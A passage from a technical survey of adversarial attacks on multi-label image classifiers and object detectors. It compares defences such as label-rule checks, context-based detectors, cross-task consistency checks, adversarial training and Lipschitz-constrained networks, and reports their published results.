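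The attacks aimed to hide one randomly chosen label within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.004, or about one grey level. The table shows the share of successful attacks that the check caught. Binary relevance is a model with an independent yes/no classifier for each label.

| Classifier | Dataset | Attack ignored the other labels | Attack held all other labels fixed | Attack kept the hierarchy consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
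| ML-GCN | VOC | 71.9% | 94.9% | 0% |
| ML-GCN | NUS-WIDE | 95.2% | 84.2% | 0% |
| Asymmetric loss | VOC | 36.9% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Asymmetric loss | NUS-WIDE | 58.9% | 88.3% | 0% |
| Binary relevance | VOC | 42.6% | 91.9% | 0% |
| Binary relevance | NUS-WIDE | 79.5% | 85.8% | 0% |

The check usually detected attacks that held the other labels fixed. If a photograph contains a bicycle and no other vehicle, for example, hiding "bicycle" leaves "wheeled vehicle" with no label to support it. But an attacker can hide one of several related objects without breaking the hierarchy. If the photograph also contains a car, "motor vehicle" still supports "wheeled vehicle".

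The attacks in the last column, which kept the hierarchy consistent, succeeded about as often as the others, even with a budget of one grey level. They hid the target label in 93% to 100% of images, and the check never caught them. On VOC with ML-GCN they succeeded every time, compared with 99.1% for the attacks that held the other labels fixed.

Later results also cast doubt on the high detection rates. In their 2024 paper, Mahmood and Elhamifar again attacked ML-GCN on VOC while holding the other labels fixed, this time with a budget of 0.01. The attack succeeded on 99.9% of images, and on 68.9% of images it succeeded with a consistent prediction. A consistency check would therefore have caught only about 31% of the successful attacks, compared with 94.9% in the earlier paper. On NUS-WIDE, it would have caught about 72%, compared with 84.2%.

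The two papers differ in their budgets and in how they chose and averaged over target labels, so it is unclear which difference matters most. But 94.9% is not a stable estimate of how often the check catches careless attackers.

The 2022 paper does not report how often the check rejects unattacked images, so we can't tell whether the check would be usable even against attackers who don't know about it. A classifier that often returned "vehicle" without a specific type of vehicle would cause many false alarms.

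### The argument for rule checks

The case for rejecting inconsistent label sets rests on three premises:

1. Correct label sets obey the rules.
2. The classifier's predictions on unattacked images obey the rules.
3. Successful attacks produce label sets that break the rules.

If all three hold, a defender can catch attacks without rejecting many ordinary images.

**Correct label sets obey the rules.** Whether this holds depends on who writes the rules, but the defence tolerates some mistakes. Melacci and colleagues tested three faulty versions of the ANIMALS rules. In one, they altered four rules (for example, making feathers imply a mammal). In another, they added four false rules, and in the third, they loosened four conclusions, such as changing "zebra" to "zebra or tiger". Training on faulty rules lowered accuracy, but rejection still helped considerably against transferred attacks,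 because the correct rules partly made up for the faulty ones. Loosening the conclusions did the most harm. With all three versions, rejection worked better on a classifier trained without the faulty rules.

Missing rules leave gaps for an attacker. When the researchers removed every rule that mentioned mammals or birds, rejection still helped against transferred attacks, but less than with the full set. Even the full set has gaps. No rule requires an ostrich to be a bird or forbids it to fly. An attacker can therefore replace the label "albatross" with "ostrich" and remove "good flier", and the resulting labels satisfy every rule even though they describe an ostrich that flies.

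Predictions on unattacked images obey the rules only roughly, and how closely they do so varies by dataset. For the fine-tuned models trained with rules, the average penalty on unattacked test images was 0.09 on ANIMALS, 0.44 on CIFAR-100 and 0.84 on PASCAL-Part. These totals come from different sets of rules, so they are not strictly comparable, but higher penalties on unattacked images generally force the defender to either set a higher threshold or reject more of those images.

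An informed attacker defeats the premise that successful attacks break the rules. The rules exclude impossible label sets, but many possible sets are still wrong for a given image. In the example with cats and motorbikes, four of the 16 label sets satisfy every rule: "animal", "cat and animal", "vehicle", and "motorbike and vehicle". When one of these is correct, the other three are wrong but still pass the check. Under CIFAR-100's strict rules, 99 wrong label sets pass for every image.

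Rules can still make an attack harder by forcing the attacker to change more labels. On ANIMALS, attackers needed larger changes to do the same damage to a classifier trained with rules. The WordNet results show that the added difficulty can be negligible, probably because related labels share features and tend to change together.

Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, found a similar limit for backdoor attacks, in which the attacker corrupts some of the training data so that the model misbehaves whenever a chosen trigger appears in an image. They compared ordinary networks with DeepProbLog, a system that recognises concepts in an image and derives its answer from them by fixed logical rules. Across four tasks and eight backdoor settings, the rules could block attacks whose intended answer contradicted them, but they gave only limited protection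 when the attacker would accept any wrong answer.

Melacci and colleagues argue that attackers often won't know the rules. That may be true of some specialised rules, but WordNet is public, and anyone can guess that a cat is an animal. Attacks can also succeed without using the rules. With full access to the plain ANIMALS classifier with rejection, APGD-CE reduced accuracy to 36.8% without them, compared with 39.3% under the knowledge-aware attack. The researchers found that APGD-CE sometimes produced predictions that were confidently wrong but still consistent with the rules. Even when the attack was transferred from a substitute model, the full defence accepted wrong answers on 17.8% of images.

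Rules may be more useful where they limit the input itself. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) studied classifiers for network intrusions and phishing, where some combinations of input features cannot occur. For example, network traffic that uses the UDP protocol cannot carry TCP flags. Up to 82% of the adversarial examples broke constraints learned from data, and enforcing those constraints raised accuracy by up to 34%. An attacker on an image classifier faces no comparable limit, because almost any combination of pixel values is a valid image. The rules can apply only to the predicted labels, which the attacker can also change.

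Label rules are weakest against attacks that hide an object, which are among the most worrying. In a street photograph with a person, a bicycle and a car, every subset of the three labels is logically possible. Hiding the person breaks no rule unless the classifier also has labels such as "head" or "organism", and the attacker may be able to hide those as well. To notice that a person is missing, a defender needs evidence beyond logic, such as learned knowledge of which objects usually appear together.

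## Detecting attacks from context and from disagreement between tasks

Stop signs usually stand at junctions, near a stop line or a street name sign, and speed limit signs rarely do. If an attacker makes a model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the resulting label set breaks no logical rule, so hand-written rules and WordNet checks would accept it. A system that has learned from photographs which objects usually appear together could flag it.

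Researchers have mostly developed this idea for object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image and label it. An attacker can change an object's label, hide an object, or add one that isn't there. A multi-label classifier returns labels without boxes, so most of these methods would need changes to protect one.

### One autoencoder per class

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, introduced a context check called SCEME. It works with Faster R-CNN, an object detector that first proposes regions likely to contain an object and then classifies each region. SCEME checks an image in four steps:

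1. It takes the features that Faster R-CNN computed for each region, and adds a set of features for the whole scene.
2. A second network updates each region's features using those of the other regions and the scene. The useful evidence may come from other regions on the same object, from other objects, from the background or from the scene as a whole.
3. SCEME builds a "context profile" for each region. This contains the region's original features and four "gate" vectors, which record how much the second network kept of those features and how much it took from elsewhere.
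4. An autoencoder for the region's predicted class tries to reconstruct the profile. If the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, SCEME flags the region.

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it through a narrow layer. It reconstructs an input well only if the input resembles its training data. SCEME trains one autoencoder for each class and one for "background", which it needs to catch hidden objects, using only unattacked images. If an attacker gets a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign, the speed-limit autoencoder receives a profile typical of a stop sign and reconstructs it poorly.

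Each autoencoder needs many examples of its class. On MS-COCO, the researchers had enough for only 11 of the 80 classes, plus background.

### ROC-AUC and the main results

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean inputs. A ROC curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of clean inputs flagged at every threshold. The area under the curve, the ROC-AUC, is the same AUC as in the chest X-ray study, where 0.5 means guessing. Here it compares the errors of attacked regions with those of clean ones.

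Suppose four clean regions have errors of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four attacked regions have errors of 4, 5, 7 and 8. There are 16 ways to pair a clean region with an attacked one, and the attacked region has the higher error in 14 of them, so the AUC is 0.875. A threshold of 3.5 catches all four attacks but flags one clean region. A threshold of 6.5 flags no clean regions but misses two attacks.

Li and colleagues tested all three attack goals with both digital and physical attacks. The digital attacks made small changes to the pixels inside an object's box. The physical attacks simulated printable stickers on the object's surface by adding them to the image files. The attacker had full knowledge of Faster R-CNN but did not try to evade SCEME.

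The context-free baseline was feature squeezing, which classifies a region again after smoothing it and reducing its colour depth, and raises an alarm if the prediction changes a lot. The table gives AUCs for this baseline, SCEME without the gate vectors, and the full system.

| Attack | VOC: squeezing | VOC: no gates | VOC: full SCEME | COCO: squeezing | COCO: no gates | COCO: full SCEME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
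| Digital, change label | 0.724 | 0.866 | 0.938 | 0.681 | 0.901 | 0.959 |
| Digital, hide | 0.620 | 0.976 | 0.981 | 0.682 | 0.976 | 0.984 |
| Digital, make appear | 0.597 | 0.828 | 0.869 | 0.578 | 0.810 | 0.886 |
| Physical, change label | 0.779 | 0.947 | 0.973 | 0.699 | 0.972 | 0.989 |
| Physical, hide | 0.661 | 0.964 | 0.976 | 0.687 | 0.954 | 0.968 |
| Physical, make appear | 0.653 | 0.927 | 0.970 | 0.540 | 0.971 | 0.989 |

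The full system's AUC exceeded 0.95 in nine of the 12 tests and beat that of feature squeezing in all of them. However, much of this advantage did not depend on modelling context explicitly, since the gate vectors raised the AUC by at most 0.076, and by less than 0.01 for digital hiding attacks. The region features already carry some context, because deep networks draw on a wide area of the image. A simpler baseline using only statistics on which classes appear together did much worse, with AUCs between 0.55 and 0.81 for changed labels.

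Context can also lead SCEME to flag the wrong object. In one image, the attacker changed a horse's label, and SCEME flagged an unaltered person nearby because the false label had changed that person's context. The researchers found that this rarely happened.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

AUC is a poor measure of how useful an alarm would be when almost every image is clean. Suppose a system processes a million images, of which an attacker has altered 100. With a 5% false-positive rate, the system raises 49,995 false alarms on the 999,900 clean images. Even if it catches every attack, only about one alarm in 500 is real. A camera that classified one image per second would raise a false alarm every 20 seconds on average.

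Li and colleagues measured how many of 1,000 attacked stop signs SCEME caught at several false-positive rates. Applied to the same million images, their figures give:

| False-positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 99,990 | 93 | 0.09% |
| 5% | 89% | 49,995 | 89 | 0.18% |
| 1% | 74% | 9,999 | 74 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 54% | 1,000 | 54 | 5.1% |

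This calculation favors SCEME because its false-positive rates are per region, and an image contains many regions. If an image had 20 regions with independent errors, a rate of 0.1% per region would cause false alarms on 2% of clean images, and a rate of 5% would cause them on 64%.

In the example above, a system that caught every attack would need a false-positive rate of 0.01% for half of its alarms to be real. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026), a recent single-label method, comes much closer to this rate. It flagged 27 of 100,000 clean images (0.027%) while catching 99.97% of successful PGD attacks on a CLIP classifier. At those rates, the example would produce 270 false alarms and 100 real ones.

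At such low false-alarm rates, the few clean images that look most like attacks determine the threshold. VoteAlign therefore trains partly on those images, and it raises an alarm only if two separate tests agree. The attacks in its evaluation were designed to fool only the classifier, not to evade the alarm.

### Predicting each object from the others

SCEME reads the internal features of Faster R-CNN, so a defender who switches to another object detector has to rebuild it. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes*, avoided this by using only the object detector's output. Their method, SCENE-BERT, treats a scene as a sentence:

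1. It divides the image into a 3 by 3 grid and turns each object into a "word" made up of its label and its grid cell, such as "car, bottom left".
2. It hides one word at a time, and a language model predicts the missing word from the others. The model has learned from the true labels of ordinary photographs.
3. It records the probability that the language model gave to the word that was actually there.
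4. It takes the lowest of these probabilities as the score for the whole image, and raises an alarm if the score is below a threshold.

Suppose a street scene contains a person, a car and a bus, and an attacker changes "bus" to "boat". The language model might give "person" a probability of 0.5, "car" 0.4 and "boat" 0.001. The image's score is 0.001, which is low enough to raise an alarm. If the attacker hides the bus instead, only "person" and "car" remain, which are still plausible together.

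The experiments used attacks that changed each pixel value by at most ten grey levels, and produced these AUCs:

| Dataset | Object detector | Change label | Hide | Make appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Faster R-CNN | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| VOC | YOLO | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| COCO | YOLO | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

Hiding attacks were the hardest to catch, and on COCO the method was barely better than guessing. COCO images contain 7.7 objects on average, so the rest of the scene usually looks normal when one is hidden. SCEME detected hiding attacks much better on VOC, with a per-image AUC of 0.95, because it also examines the region where the object was.

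SCENE-BERT also misses plausible substitutions, such as a bus that becomes a car. Yin and colleagues argue that these do less harm, since a self-driving car that labels a bus as a car is still unlikely to hit it. Their argument does not apply to attacks that hide a pedestrian.

SCENE-BERT would be the easiest of these methods to adapt to a multi-label classifier, because it needs only labels and rough positions. But a classifier doesn't provide positions, and ignoring them in the score lowered the AUC for all three attacks on VOC.

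### Attacks that respect context

In *ADC*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), a team that included several of SCEME's designers, later tested SCEME against attackers who knew about it. The attacks aimed to fool the object detector while keeping reconstruction errors low throughout the image. SCEME flagged an image if any region's reconstruction error exceeded a threshold, which the researchers set so that 10% of clean images raised a false alarm. The table shows the share of successful attacks that SCEME caught.

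| Dataset | Attack goal | Attacker ignores context | Attacker respects context |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Change label | 80.1% | 9.5% |
| VOC | Hide | 69.9% | 12.8% |
| VOC | Make appear | 56.4% | 3.6% |
| COCO | Change label | 88.1% | 16.3% |
| COCO | Hide | 88.8% | 24.5% |
| COCO | Make appear | 80.7% | 13.9% |

On VOC, the check became almost useless. It was less likely to flag an image with a false object that fit the context than to flag a clean image.

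Respecting context made some attacks harder. On VOC, the share that fooled the object detector fell from 90.5% to 68.2% for attacks that made an object appear, but stayed at 98.6% for attacks that hid one. Across both datasets, between 57% and 86% of attempts fooled the detector while respecting context. Attacks on COCO tended to succeed less often as the number of objects in an image rose, perhaps because the attacker had to keep more objects consistent with each other. Attacks could also have side effects. In one image, making the detector label a car as a television also made it detect a table in the car park.

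Keeping SCEME's weights secret did not help much. When attackers knew only its general design and trained their own copy on different photographs, SCEME caught only 4% to 13% of their successful attacks on VOC.

The study did not test attacks on SCENE-BERT, but an attacker who knew about it could often evade it by choosing a plausible false label. A newer paper, *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), instead learns how a model's responses to many general text prompts normally relate to each other, and its tests include attackers who know about the detector.

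### Checking one task against another

A self-driving car may run several vision models on the same image, for example to find objects and to estimate distances. An attack on one model may not affect the others, or may affect them differently, so a defender can look for disagreement between their outputs.

*Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compares the edges in a camera image, a depth map computed from it, and a segmentation map, also computed from it, which assigns a class to every pixel. The method raises an alarm if at least two of the three pairs match poorly. With a 5% false-positive rate on the KITTI driving dataset, it caught 96% of PGD attacks with a strength of 16 grey levels, but only 31% of those with a strength of four. At one or two grey levels, it flagged attacked images about as often as clean ones.

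The researchers also tested an attacker who tried to keep the edges consistent, and the detection rates hardly changed. They concluded that damaging the outputs and keeping them consistent are conflicting goals. A weak attack could also explain the result, since the check uses a step with no gradient and the attacker had to rely on an approximation.

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare object detection with instance segmentation, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. Two detections match if they have the same label and overlap enough, for example by 50%. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the models report N₁ and N₂ objects and M of them match, the consistency score is the harmonic mean of M/N₁ and M/N₂, which simplifies to

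C = 2M/(N₁ + N₂)

A score below a chosen threshold raises an alarm. The method needs no retraining, unlike redesigned object detectors such as RobustDet.

The main test used 1,000 driving scenes from the BDD100k dataset and 40-step PGD attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 16 grey levels. The researchers attacked six object detection models and five segmentation models one at a time, and ran the check on all 30 pairs. Every pair had an AUC above 0.85, most exceeded 0.95, and the best reached 0.999. The best pairs had similar architectures, which is surprising because attacks transfer easily between similar models. But the attacks made the two models report different false objects, which lowered the check's score.

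These attacks did enormous damage, which made them easier to notice. One cut an object detector's mAP from 30.2% to 0.18%. A more selective attack might barely change the score, as an example with ten objects shows:

| Situation | Objects from detection | Objects from segmentation | Matches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Detection reports many false objects | 30 | 10 | 2 | 0.10 |
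| One matched pedestrian hidden from detection | 9 | 10 | 8 | 0.84 |
| The same pedestrian hidden from both | 9 | 9 | 8 | 0.89 |

Chen and colleagues warn that even a threshold of 0.75 would cause false alarms on clean images. That threshold would also miss both attacks that hide the pedestrian.

They also tested attackers who knew about the check. A joint attack targeted both models, and an adaptive attack also tried to make their outputs agree. The results for one pair of models were:

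| Attack | Detection mAP | Segmentation mAP | Average consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 19.8% | 0.91 |
| Detection only | 0.04% | 7.1% | 0.10 |
| Segmentation only | 18.2% | 0.01% | 0.06 |
| Joint | 0.12% | 0.37% | 0.34 |
| Adaptive | 1.2% | 2.7% | 0.52 |

The adaptive attack raised the score but did not bring it close to the clean level, and the check still had an AUC of 0.95. This is much better than SCEME's performance against informed attackers, but the test was less demanding. The attacker still tried to ruin both outputs completely, whereas someone who wanted to hide a single object could leave most of the scene unchanged. The attack also compared the models' preliminary proposals, while the check compares their final detections. An attack that approximated the check more closely might evade it more often.

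In a physical test, the team printed an altered stop sign and drove towards it from 50 metres away. The sign fooled the object detector at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still recognised it, and the check recorded the attack. The team designed the sign to fool only the object detector, so this test did not involve an informed attacker.

### Unusual scenes and single objects

A detector that relies on learned context treats rare combinations of objects as a sign of an attack, but unusual scenes also occur without one. For example, it could flag a real horse on a motorway, which a driver needs to know about. Standard datasets contain few such scenes, so false-positive rates measured on them may be too low.

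In *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to replace one object in each of 97,722 COCO photographs, usually with something out of place. They trained three small vision-language models to judge whether an object's size, location and neighbouring objects made sense. On 2,000 unaltered photographs, the models wrongly flagged the size of 16.8% of objects, the location of 8.6% and the neighbours of 13.0%. These models were not attack detectors, but an alarm triggered by any one of these flags would go off for at least one ordinary object in six.

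Unusual surroundings also make the labels less reliable. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) placed single objects on new natural backgrounds and ran five object detectors on the results. The number of missed objects rose by 90% to 227% without any attack. A context check that uses only the labels cannot distinguish these misses from a hiding attack.

Resetting a detector's threshold for a new kind of scene can reduce false alarms, but it may also weaken detection. Wan and Yang set the threshold of GeoLID, an earlier detector based on image features, to give at most 0.5% false alarms on ImageNet. On satellite images, it flagged 57% of clean inputs. Recalibrating it on satellite images cut the false alarm rate to 0.2%, but the share of attacks it caught fell from 84% to 29%. Their own method raised no false alarms on 2,000 clean satellite images.

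When an image has only one object, SCENE-BERT has no other objects from which to predict the label, so its experiments excluded such images. SCEME can still use the background and the object's appearance. For digital attacks that changed a label on VOC, its AUC was 0.93 on images with one object and between 0.89 and 0.91 on images with two to six.

The consistency score between tasks becomes very coarse when an image contains only one object. If both models report one object, the score can only be 0 or 1, so a single disagreement about a label, even one not caused by an attack, raises an alarm. If an attacker hides the only object from both models, the formula divides zero by zero. The defender must therefore decide in advance how to treat images in which neither model finds anything, and an empty road produces the same result.

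## Making object detectors less sensitive

An object detector returns a box with each label, unlike an image-level classifier. Discarding the boxes and any repeated labels leaves a multi-label prediction, so a defence for object detectors can also protect a set of labels. Several research groups have tested such defences on the same dataset with the same attack budget, which makes their results easier to compare than those for multi-label classifiers.

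### From candidate boxes to detections

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, describe how a typical object detector works:

1. The network proposes many candidate boxes, each with a position, a size and a score for every class.
2. A threshold rule discards candidates whose highest score is too low.
3. A filter called non-maximum suppression discards any candidate that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring one, because several candidates often cover the same object.

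A detection usually counts as correct if its label is right and its box overlaps the true box by at least 50% (the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover). To compute average precision, researchers then rank detections by score instead of images. On MS-COCO, they often use a stricter mAP that averages the results at ten overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%.

The filter also lets attackers remove a correct box without changing that box. Suppose a pedestrian is 100 pixels tall. Candidate A covers the top 80 pixels and candidate B only the top 45, both at full width, so they overlap the true box by 80% and 45%, and each other by 56%. If A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.6, a filter with a 50% limit keeps A and deletes B, and the detection is correct. If an attacker raises B's score to 0.95, the filter keeps B and deletes A, and B is too small to count as correct.

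### Vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling

A vanishing attack makes the model miss objects, and a fabrication attack makes it report objects that aren't there. A mislabelling attack keeps the correct boxes but changes their labels, for example from "stop sign" to "umbrella", according to *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020). In multi-label classification, these attacks correspond to hiding, adding and replacing labels.

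Chow and colleagues built all three from the loss used in training. For a vanishing attack, the attacker treats "no objects" as the correct answer and changes the image to lower the loss. For a mislabelling attack, the attacker does the same with the model's own boxes and a wrong label for each. For a fabrication attack, the attacker takes the model's original detections as the correct answer and raises the loss. On VOC, ten steps within an ℓ∞ budget of about eight grey levels gave these mAP scores in percent:

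| Attack | YOLOv3 | SSD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4 | 78.1 |
| Vanishing | 0.3 | 5.6 |
| Fabrication | 1.4 | 7.3 |
| Mislabelling, with the least likely class | 1.7 | 0.8 |

All three attacks targeted every object in the image, so the scores don't measure how easily an attacker could hide one pedestrian and leave the other detections intact.

### Adversarial training from 2019 to 2022

An object detector's training loss combines a classification loss, which penalises wrong labels, with a localisation loss, which penalises badly placed boxes. Both depend on features from the same base network. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, found that the gradients of the two losses point in partly different directions, so they can interfere with each other when an attacker uses their sum.

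The paper's method, MTD, makes two attacked versions of each training image, one targeting each of the detector's two losses, and trains on whichever has the higher total loss. On VOC, with an ℓ∞ budget of eight grey levels, the trained model scored 29.1% mAP under a classification attack, compared with 18.3% for a model trained against attacks on the sum of the two losses.

*Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* introduced CWAT, which corrects an imbalance between classes. If ten candidate boxes match people and one matches a dog, people account for ten of the eleven terms in the loss, so an attack may hardly affect the dog. CWAT averages the loss within each class and then across classes, so people and the dog each count for half. It also caps the loss from any one object.

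CWAT helped most on MS-COCO, where images contain more classes. It scored 14.2% there under a classification attack, compared with 13.0% for MTD. On clean images, CWAT's mAP was 23.7% and MTD's was 24.2%, both far below the undefended model's 45.1%.

Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, tried to avoid this drop in clean accuracy. They found that a training step on attacked images usually raised the loss on clean ones, and vice versa, so their model, RobustDet, processes the two kinds of image with different weights. A small network, the discriminator, computes a set of proportions from the image, and the detector mixes several sets of convolution weights in those proportions. RobustDet appeared to solve the problem, with 75.4% mAP on clean VOC images and 41.5% under a classification attack.

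Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, repeated the tests with a stronger attack. Earlier researchers had used PGD steps as large as the whole budget, so an attacker starting from the original image with a budget of eight grey levels could only leave a pixel value unchanged or change it by the full eight. Li, Chen and Hu took 20 steps of two grey levels instead. The table compares their results with earlier ones, all for SSD on VOC with the same budget.

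| Defence | Earlier: clean | Earlier: classification attack | Earlier: localisation attack | Retest: clean | Retest: classification attack | Retest: localisation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Plain adversarial training | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 |
| MTD | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 |
| CWAT | 51.3 | 22.4 | 36.7 | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 |
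| RobustDet | 75.4 | 41.5 | 45.2 | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 |

RobustDet did worse than the undefended model, even though Li and colleagues used its published weights and changed only the step size. They found that the discriminator detected only large changes, so an attack that took small steps could easily bypass it. MTD and CWAT kept about 20% mAP under the classification attack but were no better than plain adversarial training.

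The choice of backbone, the part of the network that extracts features, mattered much more. Li and colleagues replaced the usual backbone, trained on clean ImageNet photographs, with one adversarially trained on ImageNet. They also changed the optimiser and used a faster form of adversarial training. With the object detector Faster R-CNN, these changes raised mAP under the classification attack from 19.0% to 32.2%, and clean mAP from 58.5% to 69.7%.

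### Current object detectors

Newer object detectors are more accurate on clean images, but not reliably more robust. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) tested 61 models against PGD and the closely related BIM, and found no clear correlation between clean mAP and mAP under attack. Models with transformer backbones were only slightly more robust than convolutional ones. The benchmark uses generic attacks, which may miss weaknesses specific to object detection.

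Many leading detectors now belong to the DETR family, which predicts a set of objects directly, without needing non-maximum suppression. These models use attention, which determines how much information each location in the image takes from other locations. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, found DETR models about as vulnerable as convolutional ones. Attacks transferred well between versions of DETR but poorly to Faster R-CNN.

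In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) developed a stronger attack that targets the model's attention instead of its detections. The attacker chooses a corrupted attention pattern for the locations inside detected objects, such as equal attention to every location, and uses PGD to push the model towards it. On MS-COCO, ten steps within eight grey levels cut a DETR model's mAP from 42.1% to 0.97%. For DINO, a more recent model with a large transformer backbone, mAP fell from 56.8% to 1.44%. The strongest earlier attack had left it at 7.3%, so a test that attacked only DINO's outputs would have overestimated its robustness.

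Results on driving scenes are similar. Chen and colleagues attacked six object detectors in their study of consistency between tasks, and the mAP of all six fell from around 30% on clean images to between 0.01% and 1.5%. Two of the six had transformer backbones.

Adversarial training can make a detector more robust to one attack but more vulnerable to another. *PBCAT* (2025) presents a training method to defend against adversarial patches and clothing, and tests it on photographs of pedestrians. For FCOS, a convolutional object detector, ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training raised average precision from 0% to 30.1% against a clothing pattern, but lowered it from 53.9% to 29.9% against a patch. Training with PBCAT raised average precision against the same patch to 58.0%.

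### Lipschitz constants

Another approach limits how much any small change to the input can alter the network's output, whichever attack produced the change. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) does this for SSD, the object detector used in most of the earlier experiments.

A function f has a Lipschitz constant of at most L if, for every input x and every change δ,

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂

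If L is 1, a change of length 3 to the image can move the output by at most 3.

The constants of successive layers multiply. If the first layer has a constant of 2 and the second a constant of 3, a change of length 1 to the image becomes at most 2 after the first layer and at most 6 after the second. Across sixteen layers, lowering each constant from 2 to 1 lowers the maximum factor from 65,536 to 1. The product is an upper limit, because the change that one layer stretches most may not be the one that the next layer stretches most. Computing the exact constant of a deep network is infeasible, so the researchers controlled each layer's constant instead.

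### How LipSSD constrains its layers

The Lipschitz constant of a convolution is its spectral norm, so dividing the weights by that norm makes the constant 1. But this can shrink useful signals. A layer's singular values are the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions, and the spectral norm is the largest of them. If a layer has singular values of 1 and 0.5, ten such layers could shrink a signal to about a thousandth of its size. Gradients shrink in the same way, which makes the network harder to train.

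An orthogonal convolution avoids this by keeping all the singular values close to 1. LipSSD arranges the convolution's weights as a matrix M, divides it by its spectral norm, and repeatedly applies the formula

M ← 1.5 M − 0.5 M Mᵀ M

This changes each singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. A value of 1 stays the same, while repeated steps raise 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. A final scaling factor keeps the Lipschitz constant of the full convolution, which applies these weights at many overlapping positions, at or below 1. The procedure runs throughout training. The final weights work in ordinary convolutions, so the trained model runs as fast as standard SSD.

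The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. Its Lipschitz constant is already 1, but it loses information. For example, the pair (3, −2), with a length of 3.6, becomes (3, 0), with a length of 3. LipSSD instead uses GroupSort, which sorts the values within small groups, so the pair becomes (−2, 3) and keeps its length. Most of its pooling layers, which summarise small areas of the image, return the square root of the sum of squares instead of the maximum. One max-pooling layer with overlapping windows remains, and its constant of 3 triples the overall limit.

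Developers can trade accuracy for robustness through a temperature τ in the classification loss:

loss = (1/τ) · CE(τ · f(x), y)

CE is the cross-entropy and y is the correct class. An ordinary network can lower this loss by making all its scores larger, but a Lipschitz network can do so only to a limited extent. If there are two classes and the correct one leads by 0.5, its probability is 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.993 at τ = 10. At the higher temperature, widening the lead barely lowers the loss, so training mostly corrects images that the network still gets wrong. This improves accuracy, but a small change to the image may be enough to reverse the lead. A lower temperature tends to widen the leads but reduce clean accuracy.

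Lébé and colleagues applied the temperature only to the classification loss, but lowering it also made the model more robust to localisation attacks. They suggest that the lower temperature changes the features that classification and localisation share.

They also tested a variant called SLipSSD, which multiplies each convolution's output by a factor based on its numbers of inputs and outputs. The scaling improves clean accuracy but raises the Lipschitz constant.

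### Results on VOC, KITTI and LARD

The main tests used VOC and two datasets for safety-critical tasks. KITTI contains road scenes with cars, cyclists and pedestrians, while LARD contains simulated views of runways from approaching aircraft. The researchers used PGD on each loss, Chow and colleagues' three attacks, and DAG, an older attack on the labels of candidate boxes. The attacks ran for 40 to 100 steps with full access to the models. The table gives mAP in percent at an overlap threshold of 50%, with an ℓ2 budget of 3 on VOC and 1 on KITTI and LARD.

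| Attack | VOC: SSD | VOC: SLipSSD | VOC: LipSSD | KITTI: SSD | KITTI: SLipSSD | KITTI: LipSSD | LARD: SSD | LARD: SLipSSD | LARD: LipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 65.1 | 56.6 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 76.8 | 95.1 | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Classification | 1.8 | 7.4 | 16.6 | 22.9 | 53.8 | 65.3 | 2.6 | 17.2 | 22.4 |
| Localisation | 2.6 | 16.4 | 33.2 | 27.5 | 63.8 | 70.4 | 1.6 | 15.4 | 20.3 |
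| DAG | 0.0 | 7.0 | 25.7 | 20.9 | 67.2 | 73.6 | – | – | – |
| Fabrication | 1.9 | 24.1 | 41.4 | 21.1 | 66.5 | 74.0 | 4.3 | 34.8 | 45.8 |
| Vanishing | 2.2 | 19.5 | 37.4 | 32.7 | 76.3 | 75.9 | 16.0 | 24.4 | 47.7 |
| Mislabelling | 1.2 | 40.0 | 52.0 | 34.8 | 76.3 | 76.4 | – | – | – |

On VOC, LipSSD was much more robust than SSD, but its clean mAP was 22 points lower. On KITTI and LARD, both constrained models stayed within three points of SSD on clean images. KITTI has only three classes and LARD has one, so the smaller loss may not carry over to a classifier with 80 labels.

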